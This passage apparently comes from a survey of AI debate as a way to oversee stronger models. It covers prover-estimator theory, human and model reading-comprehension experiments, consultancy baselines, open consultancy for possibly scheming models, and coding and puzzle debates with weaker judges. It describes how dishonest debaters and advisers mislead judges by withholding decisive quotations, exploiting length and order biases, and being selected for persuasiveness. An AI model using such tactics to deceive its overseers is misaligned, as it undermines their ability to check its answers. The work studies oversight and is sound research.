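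### Whether this solves the original problem

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work on prover-estimator debate but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive debate. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, asked whether she already knew that only completeness was at risk, or doubted that the efficient estimators in the proof matter in practice.

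Barnes replied that the protocol does not solve the examples in her original post. She had always considered obfuscation a problem of completeness, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was accepting honest arguments that look just like dishonest ones.

In one of Barnes's examples, a dishonest prover claims that no range contains a factor of RSA-2048. Bob can now win by spreading his doubt over the ranges. But the honest argument that the number is composite includes a proof that a primality test works, and a proof usually needs every one of its steps. The honest argument about the streetcar was fragile too. Barnes remarked that the protocol's definition of stability rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but ρ is then as large as the number of necessary steps,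 so debate has no advantage over checking them all.

A lower bound from Li and colleagues supports her objection. They prove that if the most stable way of splitting a claim has a given ρ at each level, no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can find a flaw with fewer than about ρ*ᵈ* questions. Getting around this bound would require assuming something about how human judgements are structured, which theoretical work on debate has so far avoided.

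Irving agreed with Barnes and listed three requirements: the honest prover's argument must be stable, it must be compact, and the prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly. The last requirement rules out an algebraic trick that rewrites any problem so that there is plenty of independent evidence, because the prover may be unable to evaluate that evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims as proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify them, and use debate for questions that rest on many uncertain observations.

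Pfau's open question was how often stable arguments exist in practice. He expected language models to apply much of what they learn on checkable problems to problems that are harder to check, so he thought the value of debate depends on how hard it is to make this transfer more reliable. He proposed testing debaters on whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, with the textbook's proof hidden from the judge. A dishonest debater could offer a valid proof that no textbook would use, and the honest debater would have to argue from a sense of what is natural in mathematics. Pfau did not know what independent evidence for such an argument would look like.

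#### The estimator must know what the prover knows

Another reader, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not, since she can then steer the debate to subclaims he has misjudged. Irving answered that in the theory, both debaters have the same heuristics, as when they are copies of one model. If Bob can also read Alice's reasoning or her context, Irving thinks she should be unable to hide anything from him. This would fail with a stronger or very different prover. Irving thinks any result of this kind requires some form of "B knows what A knows".

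This narrows condition 5. The debaters no longer need unlimited computation, but they do need to be equally able. Training two copies of a model might achieve this, but pairing models from different developers would not. *How to Avoid Debate* gives the assumption of equal ability as a reason to look for methods with a single prover.

Condition 3 remains as demanding as before. A reader, Charlie Steiner, imagined people who rate every negatively worded claim as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and picks among them, so she could word them to exploit this bias. Bob could predict the biased verdicts, but if they contradicted each other, he would fail the consistency check. Irving called systematic bias a big issue and added that it can make the answer wrong even if people examine every branch of the argument. Changing the rules of debate can therefore solve only part of the problem.

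### Predictions that an experiment could check

Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not expect anyone to use the protocol exactly as written, but they recommend keeping some of its features in experiments. The debaters should have different tasks, with the prover proposing and defending a solution and the estimator judging how plausible the evidence is. The estimator should state probabilities, which experimenters could get from repeated samples or from the probabilities a model assigns to its next words. Experimenters should follow each training update to the prover with several to the estimator, because the theory assumes the estimator has adapted to the prover's current strategy.

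Such training can still fail. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on a version of the protocol, and the models learned degenerate strategies.

The theory predicts that a lying prover will do no better than chance at guessing whether a well-trained estimator's estimates are too high or too low. If she consistently does better, she knows something about the flaws that the estimator does not. The training needed should also depend more on ρ than on the number of subclaims. An argument from many overlapping pieces of evidence should give a useful signal after about ρ*ᵈ* debates, even if it has far more parts than an argument from a few necessary steps.

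Experimenters should be able to tell from the prover's average reward whether training has worked. When stable arguments exist and the prover can answer their subclaims, honest play earns at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*⁺¹, and at equilibrium the prover is right on all but a small share of questions. If the model cannot find such arguments, the reward should fall below this known threshold, which experimenters could detect without having the correct answers. With ρ at 4 and five levels, the threshold is only 1/4,096, while the reward in the final round can be as high as 1. A prover can also exceed the threshold by exploiting errors in the estimator, so before trusting a high reward, experimenters would have to train the estimator further against the same prover and check whether the reward stays high.

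## Reading tests in which the judge cannot see the passage

The physics debates revealed tactics that could beat an honest debater, but nobody counted how often they worked. To get numbers, researchers at New York University had people argue about a reading test with an answer key. Their first two experiments found no benefit from debate. Later experiments, in which the judge could not read the text at all, found a large benefit.

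### QuALITY

The test comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) and has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts, each about 1,500 to 6,000 words long. Most of the texts are science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and most of those stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s. Few people know them, and general knowledge helps little with questions about an invented plot.

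Two writers read each text and wrote ten questions about it, each with four possible answers. Five other people then tried the questions with 45 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and three or five more could read all of it at their own pace. About half of the questions, 3,360, count as hard, meaning that most of the hurried readers got them wrong. The majority vote of new readers who took their time matched the answer key on 89.1% of the hard questions, so the key is mostly reliable, but some of its answers are open to dispute.

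For a debate, experimenters keep the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. The material suits debate because the passages are long but the part that decides a question is often short, so a debater who finds that part can show the judge most of it. Readers judged that 81.3% of the hard questions need at least a long paragraph or two of context, but only 26.1% need a third of the text or more. *L-Eval* (2023), a set of tests for models that read long documents, reuses some of the questions and notes that most can be solved by extracting paragraphs.

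### Arguments with the story on the screen

The earliest experiment was reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Judges could see the story but had no time to read it. The researchers hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story. Writers earned $0.10 each time a judge chose a correct answer they had defended and $0.50 each time a judge chose a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The published collection has 2,944 arguments about 112 texts, and half of the arguments are for correct answers.

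The 194 judges came from Mechanical Turk. Three of them judged each question, and each had 90 seconds. Some saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts both writers had picked, and some saw the excerpts and the arguments.

| Shown to the judge | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Story | 62.5% to 70.2% |
| Story and excerpts | 72.3% to 74.0% |
| Story, excerpts and arguments | 67.7% to 71.7% |

The ranges cover three groups of questions, which differ in how the experimenters picked the wrong answer. In every group, the excerpts helped judges, and adding the arguments gave no further benefit. Judges also favored longer arguments, even though arguments for correct and incorrect answers were equally long on average. Ten more words in an argument made judges 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer. In a survey of 91 judges, almost a quarter said they had ignored the arguments from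 the start or had given up on them because they were too misleading.

These writers had not seen each other's arguments, so nobody exposed a lie. The same group therefore added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They tried out 32 judges, kept the more accurate half, and gave these 16 people five minutes for each judgement, with the story still visible. Judges could abstain. One pay scheme made answering worthwhile only if they were at least 60% sure, and a stricter one raised that threshold to 75%.

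| After the rebuttals | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts only, 60% scheme | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Excerpts and arguments, 60% scheme | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Excerpts only, 75% scheme | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Excerpts and arguments, 75% scheme | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. Poorly written arguments are an unlikely explanation. In a sample the researchers rated, the arguments and rebuttals averaged more than 7 out of 10, and 85% to 90% of the rebuttals clearly answered the argument they were meant to attack. The questions may have been part of the problem, since some were about things like a story's mood, where the researchers thought both answers could be defended.

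### People debating a story the judge cannot read

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, who saw only the question, two answers and whatever the debaters chose to write. Because a debater could invent events and the judge could not check them, the debaters had a tool for quoting the story. It copied the passage word for word and highlighted it in yellow, so the judge knew that the quoted text, at least, was genuine. The single pixel that each player could reveal in the cat-or-dog game served the same purpose.

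Nineteen people took part, both as debaters and as judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. They completed 413 sessions between February and August 2023. The researchers used only hard questions that readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context.

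Each debater wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. Then the judge commented or asked questions, and the debaters answered in turn. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, so together they could quote up to about 1.8% of an average story per round. An adviser in consultancy had twice the space, so the judge could receive the same amount of text per round in both formats.

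There was no time limit, but each extra round lowered the judge's score by 0.05. At the end, the judge gave each answer a probability. Before the deduction for rounds, the score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, so 50% scored −1, 99% scored close to 0, and 1% scored −6.6.

#### An invoice in a stolen car

One debate was about why Pashkov, a Russian agent in the story "The Cool War", sold small arms to the Cubans. Debater A defended the correct answer, that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans. Debater B argued that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge began by giving each answer a 50% chance of being correct.

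B had a good quotation from the sale, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." A quoted a later scene, in which the Cubans have been arrested and claim that "a fat little Russian" framed them. The judge was unsure what this had to do with the sale and gave A's answer a probability of only 30%. A then explained that Pashkov needed a stolen ambulance for his mission, and the judge raised the probability to 60%.

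The judge now asked A for proof that Pashkov had framed the Cubans, and asked B to quote the sale at greater length. A quoted a sentence in which Pashkov leaves "the invoice he had lifted from the Cubans" on the seat of a stolen car. B's longer quotation also supported A, since it showed Pashkov slipping that invoice into his pocket at the Cubans' table. The judge's final probability for the correct answer was 99%. The judge noted that A's passages came later in the story than B's and that B had not disputed them.

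Every quotation in this debate was genuine, including the one that pointed to the wrong answer. The software checks only a quotation's wording. The judge needed an opponent to find the scene that changed the meaning of Pashkov's remark, but then needed only a few lines to see the change, much as a solution to a problem in NP can be hard to find but easy to check. In a consultancy on the same question, an adviser argued for the wrong answer unopposed, and the judge did not reach the right one.

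#### Debate against consultancy

The researchers also ran sessions in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, replaced the human debaters or adviser. People judged all the sessions.

| Who argued | Sessions | Average rounds | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 154 | 2.7 | 84% |
| One person | 96 | 4.0 | 74% |
| Two copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 3.8 | 78% |
| One copy of GPT-4 | 76 | 4.2 | 80% |

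With human debaters, judges came within 8.5 points of 92.5%, the researchers' estimate of the highest accuracy possible given that some questions were faulty or ambiguous. Judges almost always started near 50%, so most of what they knew came from the debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy was only just significant (*p* = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). The researchers added consultancy four months into the study, when participants were already practised at debate, which may have widened the gap a little.

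Dishonest human advisers fooled judges 40% of the time, and judges were often confident in these wrong answers. The average score in human consultancies was −1.24, so judges would have scored better on average by immediately answering 50%. The average in human debates was −0.89. However, when judges were at least 95% confident after a human debate, they were right only 88% of the time.

With GPT-4, there was no detectable difference in judge accuracy between debate and consultancy. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had already appeared. It also argued poorly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 adviser defended a wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the correct one. An opponent has little to add when judges can already tell that the adviser is defending a wrong answer.

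Michael and colleagues examined the human sessions that ended in a wrong verdict. In 52% of those consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In 46% of the debates, the honest debater had overlooked evidence that would have helped, and in 33% the judge had stopped too soon, either after one round or just after changing sides. There were only about 25 wrong verdicts in each format, so these percentages are rough, but they are some evidence that better debaters would make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. Consistent with this, accuracy with human debaters, who were more skilled than GPT-4, was higher in debate (84% against 78%) and lower in consultancy (74% against 80%), although neither difference was statistically significant.

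They did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. That is weak evidence about the physics debates, where the difficulty came from long chains of reasoning. A question about a story is usually about what happened in it, and a quotation can show that directly.

### Models selected for persuasiveness

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models throughout so that they could vary the debaters' skill. Their main debater was GPT-4-Turbo, which they did not train to debate. It wrote 16 versions of every argument, and a second model, which had not seen the story, picked the version most likely to persuade the judge. This method, called best-of-16 sampling, needs no answer key, and the experimenters could weaken the debater by reducing the number of versions.

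The debaters wrote simultaneously for three rounds, with a limit of 150 words each per round. An adviser in consultancy could write up to 300. Software checked any text a debater marked as a quotation against the story. It labelled exact matches "verified" and everything else "unverified", and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

| Help available to the judge | Model as judge | People as judges |
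|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. The judge scored 48% without help, which suggests that it did not remember the old stories, though they are freely available online and may have been in the models' training data.

For the human tests, the team recruited 30 people and kept 21, chosen for agreeing with one another and explaining their decisions well. They gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The 60% accuracy without help was measured on a separate set of 24 questions, so the gain of 28 points is approximate. The comparison with consultancy is more reliable because both methods used the same questions.

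#### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges

Khan and colleagues then held a tournament among 20 debaters, made from four models with different amounts of selection. They rated the debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling was rated 141 points above plain Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, so it would be expected to win about 69% of debates between the two.

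All else equal, a debater did better when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. On a new set of questions, judges were also more accurate after debates between two copies of a strong debater than after debates between two copies of a weak one. In consultancy, by contrast, as the experimenters selected harder for persuasive arguments, advisers with a wrong answer gained more than advisers with a correct one, and judge accuracy fell.

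This is the reading experiments' most direct support for Irving and colleagues' central claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, but Khan and colleagues call it weak evidence about optimal play. Their debaters had been through RLHF, which makes models more inclined to be honest, and often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Some of the honest side's advantage may therefore come from the models being bad at lying. The honest side also usually won debates between humans, who have no such training, but nobody systematically varied the human debaters' skill.

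Tests with human judges gave some confirmation of this. The judges were less accurate when the debaters were Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 than in any of the team's GPT-4 experiments. The two weaker debaters did about equally well with human judges although their Elo ratings were far apart, so models and people are not persuaded by quite the same things.

#### What went wrong in the remaining debates

Judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Poor choice of quotations by the honest debater contributed to 67% of the wrong verdicts in debates. Often the debater never used a line from the story that would have settled the question. In 26% of cases, the correct answer was hard to show with quotations at all. In consultancies, the usual problem was that a dishonest adviser withheld the decisive passage. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and received none could not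 tell whether there was none or the adviser was hiding it.

Human judges tended to be more accurate when they were more confident. When the researchers excluded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on them was 94%. Combining several people's verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

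Model judges had stronger biases. They favoured longer arguments, even when these were worse, and their verdict could depend on which answer came first. The team limited argument length and ran every debate twice, swapping the order of the answers. Some model judges also accepted quotations labelled as unverified, despite their instructions.

### Why debate helped in some of these experiments

Michael and colleagues succeeded where Parrish and colleagues had found no benefit from debate, and they attributed this partly to interaction. Their judges could ask questions, and their debaters never knew which round would be the last, so any lie might be challenged. The request for a longer quotation in "The Cool War" shows how a question can help. But Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate with and without questions, and that questions from a model judge slightly lowered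 accuracy. Model judges also did best after one or two rounds, so neither interaction nor length seems to be essential.

How much the judge can see matters more. Judges with the story on screen and a few well-chosen excerpts were already right about three times in four, whereas a judge without the story starts at chance, so almost any true information will help. The experiments also used different baselines. In the two by Parrish and colleagues, judges who saw no arguments still had both writers' excerpts, so the comparison isolated the effect of the written arguments. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the judges without help had no quotations either, so the improvement from 48% to 76% includes any effect of the quotations.

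Verified quotations probably contributed a great deal. Khan and colleagues ran debates in which models could only quote, only argue, or do both. Model judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because any free text gave the dishonest side more room to mislead. This agrees with the 2022 finding by Parrish and colleagues that excerpts helped but adding arguments to them did not, which they had considered a failure of debate. The dependence on quotations also limits how far the later successes extend, since Khan and colleagues say that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could make up a different story.

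Human advisers revealed more of the story than pairs of debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), so quotations alone do not explain why debate beat consultancy. But the advisers' selections were one-sided, while an opponent in a debate supplies the passage that a dishonest adviser would leave out. This may be the most useful thing debate did in these tests.

The debaters also have to be good enough to find that passage. Michael told Quanta Magazine that Khan and colleagues had got their models to the point where results began to appear. Selection for persuasiveness cannot fully explain the difference between the studies, though. The team's first trial with human judges used GPT-4 without any selection, and debate reached at least 86%, compared with 78% for GPT-4 in the earlier study. The prompts, questions and rules for ending a debate all differed between the two studies, and no experiment has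 separated their effects.

### The adviser who has to defend a wrong answer

Both studies with a hidden story assigned the adviser the wrong answer half of the time, and the model judges were right 54% of the time in consultancy, hardly better than guessing. Critics object that this setup makes debate look good by comparison with a method nobody would want to use. A judge that simply accepted the answer of a model that could read the story would have been right about 92.5% of the time, compared with 76% with debate.

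That calculation assumes the adviser tries to be right, but debate is meant to supervise models that may not. Assigning wrong answers at least shows what happens when the adviser is dishonest. The critics argue that it tests a particular kind of dishonesty, in which the adviser lies on half of all questions whether or not the lie is plausible.

Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) proposes a different way to get truthful answers from a model that knows more than its supervisors and may be scheming, that is, secretly pursuing its own aims. Roger would let the model choose its answer and train it to make the answer and its justification as convincing as possible. If the best case for the truth persuades the judge more than the best case for any falsehood, this training should lead the model to tell the truth. Users could then trust its answers without judging each one.

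This depends on whether the truth is the most convincing thing to say. In a discussion of the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, Roger called that the main open question and said the study's results did not address it, since answering it probably requires training the advisers. The reading tests provide some evidence. Human advisers arguing for a wrong answer persuaded the judge 40% of the time. The judge's overall accuracy was 74%, so advisers arguing for the correct answer must have succeeded nearly 90% of the time, assuming the two cases were about equally common. The truth therefore had a clear advantage on average. But an adviser that chooses its answer can lie on just those questions where the lie is more convincing, and an average does not show how many there are.

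Other evidence is less favourable to Roger's idea. Khan and colleagues found that selecting for persuasiveness helped dishonest advisers more than honest ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which a single language model tried to change people's minds. When people were unsure of the answer, as a judge who has not read the story is meant to be, true and false claims were equally persuasive. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only among people already confident of the truth.

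Khan objected to open consultancy on similar grounds. He wrote that he could produce plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. A non-expert might accept either one alone, while a debate would make the judge compare them and choose. Roger's method does not strictly need that comparison. If the judge finds the true argument even slightly more convincing, training will favour it over many repetitions. But if the judge finds both fully convincing, training cannot favour the true one, and only an opponent could help. Which case is more common depends on the subject and the judge.

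The models in the main experiments had no training in debate. In a side experiment, Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on arguments from human debates, which made it a better debater but still a weaker one than Claude 2.0. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* later described models trained on QuALITY to win debates. The models of 2023 and 2024 are long out of date, so their exact accuracies are mostly of historical interest. A current model would probably miss fewer of the decisive quotations but would probably also lie better, so the old results do not show whether the honest or the dishonest debater would gain more.

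Khan and colleagues also acknowledged that their judge lacked only information, a limitation that better debaters would not have removed. Kenton and colleagues therefore included tasks with an ability gap, in which the judge sees everything the debaters see. Most later experiments with model judges have done the same.

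## Coding, mathematics and logic tasks in which the judge sees the whole problem

In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, every judge model, even the weakest, answered reading questions most accurately when given the article without a debate. In an ability gap, the judge has the whole problem and still gets it wrong, so coding, mathematics and logic tasks that show the judge everything are closer to condition 1. These tasks also lack the verified quotations that accounted for much of debate's benefit in the reading tests. The judge has to decide whether an argument is correct, which software cannot check.

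### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and reduced the answer choices to one correct and one wrong answer. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. In five others, the judge saw the same text as the debaters. These five covered school and college exam questions, very hard science questions, questions that can lead models to repeat popular falsehoods, school mathematics, and logic puzzles. The ninth task had exam questions with pictures, which the judge could also see.

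In the mathematics task, the two answers were short computer programs, and only one produced the right number. A logic puzzle gave a list of statements such as "Fae is a cat" and asked what followed from them. The correct answer was a chain of reasoning, and the wrong one was the same chain with "is" and "is not" swapped.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters for three rounds. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small Google model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. On the five text tasks where judges saw the whole problem, they were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy in which the adviser defended each answer once. Debate compared much less favorably with the same judge answering alone.

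| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | more accurate (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | no significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to use the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so there was no difference in ability for debate to make up for. That leaves the two judges of intermediate ability, which debate helped slightly or not at all. The one positive result is weak evidence, because with four comparisons a *p*-value of 0.037 is not very surprising even if debate has no effect.

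They also looked at what happens when the model chooses its side, using the transcripts in which the adviser, or one of the debaters, defended the answer the model would have given by itself. On the five text tasks, that answer was correct 84% of the time. In open consultancy, judges mostly agreed with the adviser, right or wrong. With an opponent present, they rejected many more of the wrong answers but also more of the correct ones. Overall accuracy was about the same for the strongest judge and lower for the weaker ones. This is partly because correct choices were about five times as common as wrong ones, so each percentage point lost on the correct choices cancels about five points gained on the wrong ones. Catching more errors may still be worth the lost accuracy in training, since a judge who accepts the model's errors rewards them.

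Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error of its own, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. These were failures of condition 3, a correct decision on the final step. The other 12 debates were about popular falsehoods, and in half of them the question itself was ambiguous. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models get plenty of training in answering questions but very little in judging debates, so they suggest training judges for the task.

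### How far the judge can fall behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight deteriorates as the overseer becomes weaker relative to the model it oversees. They measured each model's general strength by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The Elo gap is the difference between the ratings of the overseer and the model it oversees, and 400 points again means odds of ten to one.

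They then gave each model separate ratings for how well it judged and how well it debated. If the judge's rating is *J* and the debaters' is *D*, the judge's expected chance of picking the correct answer is

1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *J*)/400)).

In debates about 20 questions on popular falsehoods, *J* rose with a model's general strength and *D* stayed flat. Stronger debaters were no better at misleading the judge, which Engels and colleagues find promising, but they were also no better at informing it. If competition between stronger debaters helped judges find the truth, judges would have been right more often and *D* should have fallen. Khan and colleagues saw judges improve this way in their reading tests, and Kenton and colleagues saw a smaller improvement, mostly on tasks where the article was hidden from the judge.

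Engels and colleagues used these fitted lines to estimate how often a chain of overseers would succeed. In such a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each succeed 75% of the time will both succeed only 56% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps, they estimate a success rate of 51.7% for debate. The estimates for their three other games were 13.5% for finding the hidden killer in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for spotting sabotaged code, and 9.4% for stopping an AI system from escaping in a simulation.

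Debate leads here mostly because of how the games are scored. A judge who tosses a coin picks the correct answer half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. A rate of 51.7% therefore means the judge learned almost nothing from the debate. The figure is also an extrapolation to a 400-point gap. The tested models' ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no judge in the study was more than 274 points behind the debaters.

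### Debates that made judges more gullible

Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results in *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (February 2026). They used programming tasks and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer from a few examples the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. GPT-5-mini debated with the smaller GPT-5-nano as the judge, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as the judge. The debaters wrote their own solutions and chose their own positions, and the judge could accept or reject each solution separately.

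Judges were less accurate with debate than with consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, equally accurate in four and more accurate in one. Judges who saw only the proposed solutions usually did at least as well as those who read the arguments.

Debate hurt the judge's accuracy most when two GPT-5-mini debaters had both written wrong programs. In those cases, the judge was right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako attribute this to the judge's credulity, because it sees two confident models answer each other's objections and concludes that at least one of them must be right.

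"Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models", a later paper by Elasky, Goyal and colleagues, attributes the same result to faulty test programs. One task asked for a series of dates from 1 to 10 January inclusive. Both debaters returned ten dates and the judge accepted them, but the correct answer according to the test was nine, so the experiment counted the judge's sensible verdict as an error. The first study had used a cleaned-up collection of tasks, after finding 171 with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous instructions. A later audit found problems in 646 of the original 1,140 tasks, so many of these probably remained in the cleaned-up collection. Faulty tests may therefore account for some of the damage on programming tasks, but they don't explain why the speeches also failed to help on ARC-AGI. The later study used other programming problems, so its results don't distinguish between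 the two explanations for the coding result.

### A proposer and a critic

Debate won only one comparison in the first study, on ARC-AGI. One model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and each picked its best speech out of four. The judge was right 80.1% of the time with debate and 75.0% with consultancy. Elasky and colleagues used the same division of roles in their larger study, but their models did not select from several speeches.

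The proposer writes a solution, and the critic reads it and says whether it agrees. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, open consultancy, the judge sees the same solution and the proposer's defence of it, but there is no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, which are graded by hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI.

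Unlike the game in the theory, this one isn't zero-sum, because the critic may agree with the proposer and both can win or both can lose. The instructions in a published coding transcript call it a "collaborative" review.

Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 instead of accuracy, because a judge can get a high accuracy just by approving everything when most solutions are correct. The measure first scores the judge separately on the correct and the incorrect solutions. For the incorrect ones, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that were justified, and recall is the share of incorrect solutions that the judge rejected. F1 combines the two:

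F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 for correct solutions is calculated the same way from approvals, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that approves all 100 has an accuracy of 70%, but its F1 is 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge that approves 65 of the 70 correct solutions and rejects 20 of the 30 incorrect ones has an accuracy of 85% and a macro-F1 of 0.81.

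The study paired five debaters with weaker judges. Gains are in hundredths of macro-F1, with 95% intervals.

| Debater and judge | Tasks | Solved alone by debater / judge | Gain over open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | ARC | 63% / 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC | 61% / 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
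| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

For the three pairs that benefited, the judge's approvals of wrong solutions fell from 18.3% to 8.3% of all verdicts (the Gemini pair), from 27.7% to 18.5% (the Opus pair) and from 16.0% to 8.7% (the larger Qwen pair), while wrongful rejections changed little. The improvement did not come from the extra text. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent advisers on the coding problems, each defending its own solution, macro-F1 did not rise significantly for the larger Qwen pair and fell for the smaller one.

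### When a critic is useful to the judge

Elasky and colleagues infer that a gain requires a critic that is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and a judge that checks the critic's claims.

The critic-judge gap measures the first condition. It is the critic's macro-F1 minus the judge's macro-F1 when the judge sees only the solution. The critics were clearly better than the judges in the three pairs that benefited from debate. The gap was slightly negative for the gpt-oss pair and 0.7 points for the smaller Qwen pair, so those critics had almost nothing to add. The debaters in all five pairs were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but debate did nothing for two of the pairs, so this advantage isn't enough to make debate useful.

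For the second condition, Claude Opus read samples of correct verdicts and noted whether the judge had checked anything itself, for instance by working through the program on some input. On the three successful pairs, judges did their own checking in at least 88% of the sampled verdicts, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% after consultancy but only 31% after debate, and the smaller Qwen judge in 67% after consultancy and 53% after debate. No person checked Claude's labels, so the drop for gpt-oss is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

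In one gpt-oss debate, the program printed 4 instead of the correct 1 for the input 0. The critic said the program failed on this input but misreported its output. The judge wrongly replied that the program treated 0 as a special case, and approved the solution with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs can support a hypothesis but not establish a law. Even if the critic-judge gap were unrelated to the benefit of debate, it would rank the three successful pairs above the other two one time in ten by chance. Both conditions also failed on the same two pairs, so we can't tell from the comparison which condition matters. And since both ARC pairs succeeded, on puzzles the judges could rarely solve, the gap may just be a proxy for a more general difference in ability.

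A further test on the larger Qwen pair gives some independent support for the first condition. Elasky and colleagues kept the same debates and replaced only the judge, its instructions, or both. The original instructions urged the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own check.

| Judge | Instructions | Macro-F1, open consultancy | Macro-F1, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 |
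| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 |

Scores with debate barely changed, while scores without it rose. The gain from debate shrank from 14 points to 7.3 with simpler instructions, and to 3.3 when the judge was the same model as the critic. With both changes, it was 1.9 points and no longer significant. About half of the original gain therefore came from instructions that made the smaller judge worse alone. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more robust estimate for this pair.

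On the successful pairs, judges who heard the critic scored within three points of the critic itself, so asking the critic directly would have worked about as well. A separate judge is useful if the critic might lie, but these critics were not told to lie. They did make honest mistakes, and on coding problems they objected to a correct solution in 3.0% to 10.7% of debates. A critic that deliberately made up plausible faults would be a much harder test.

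### One failing input is enough

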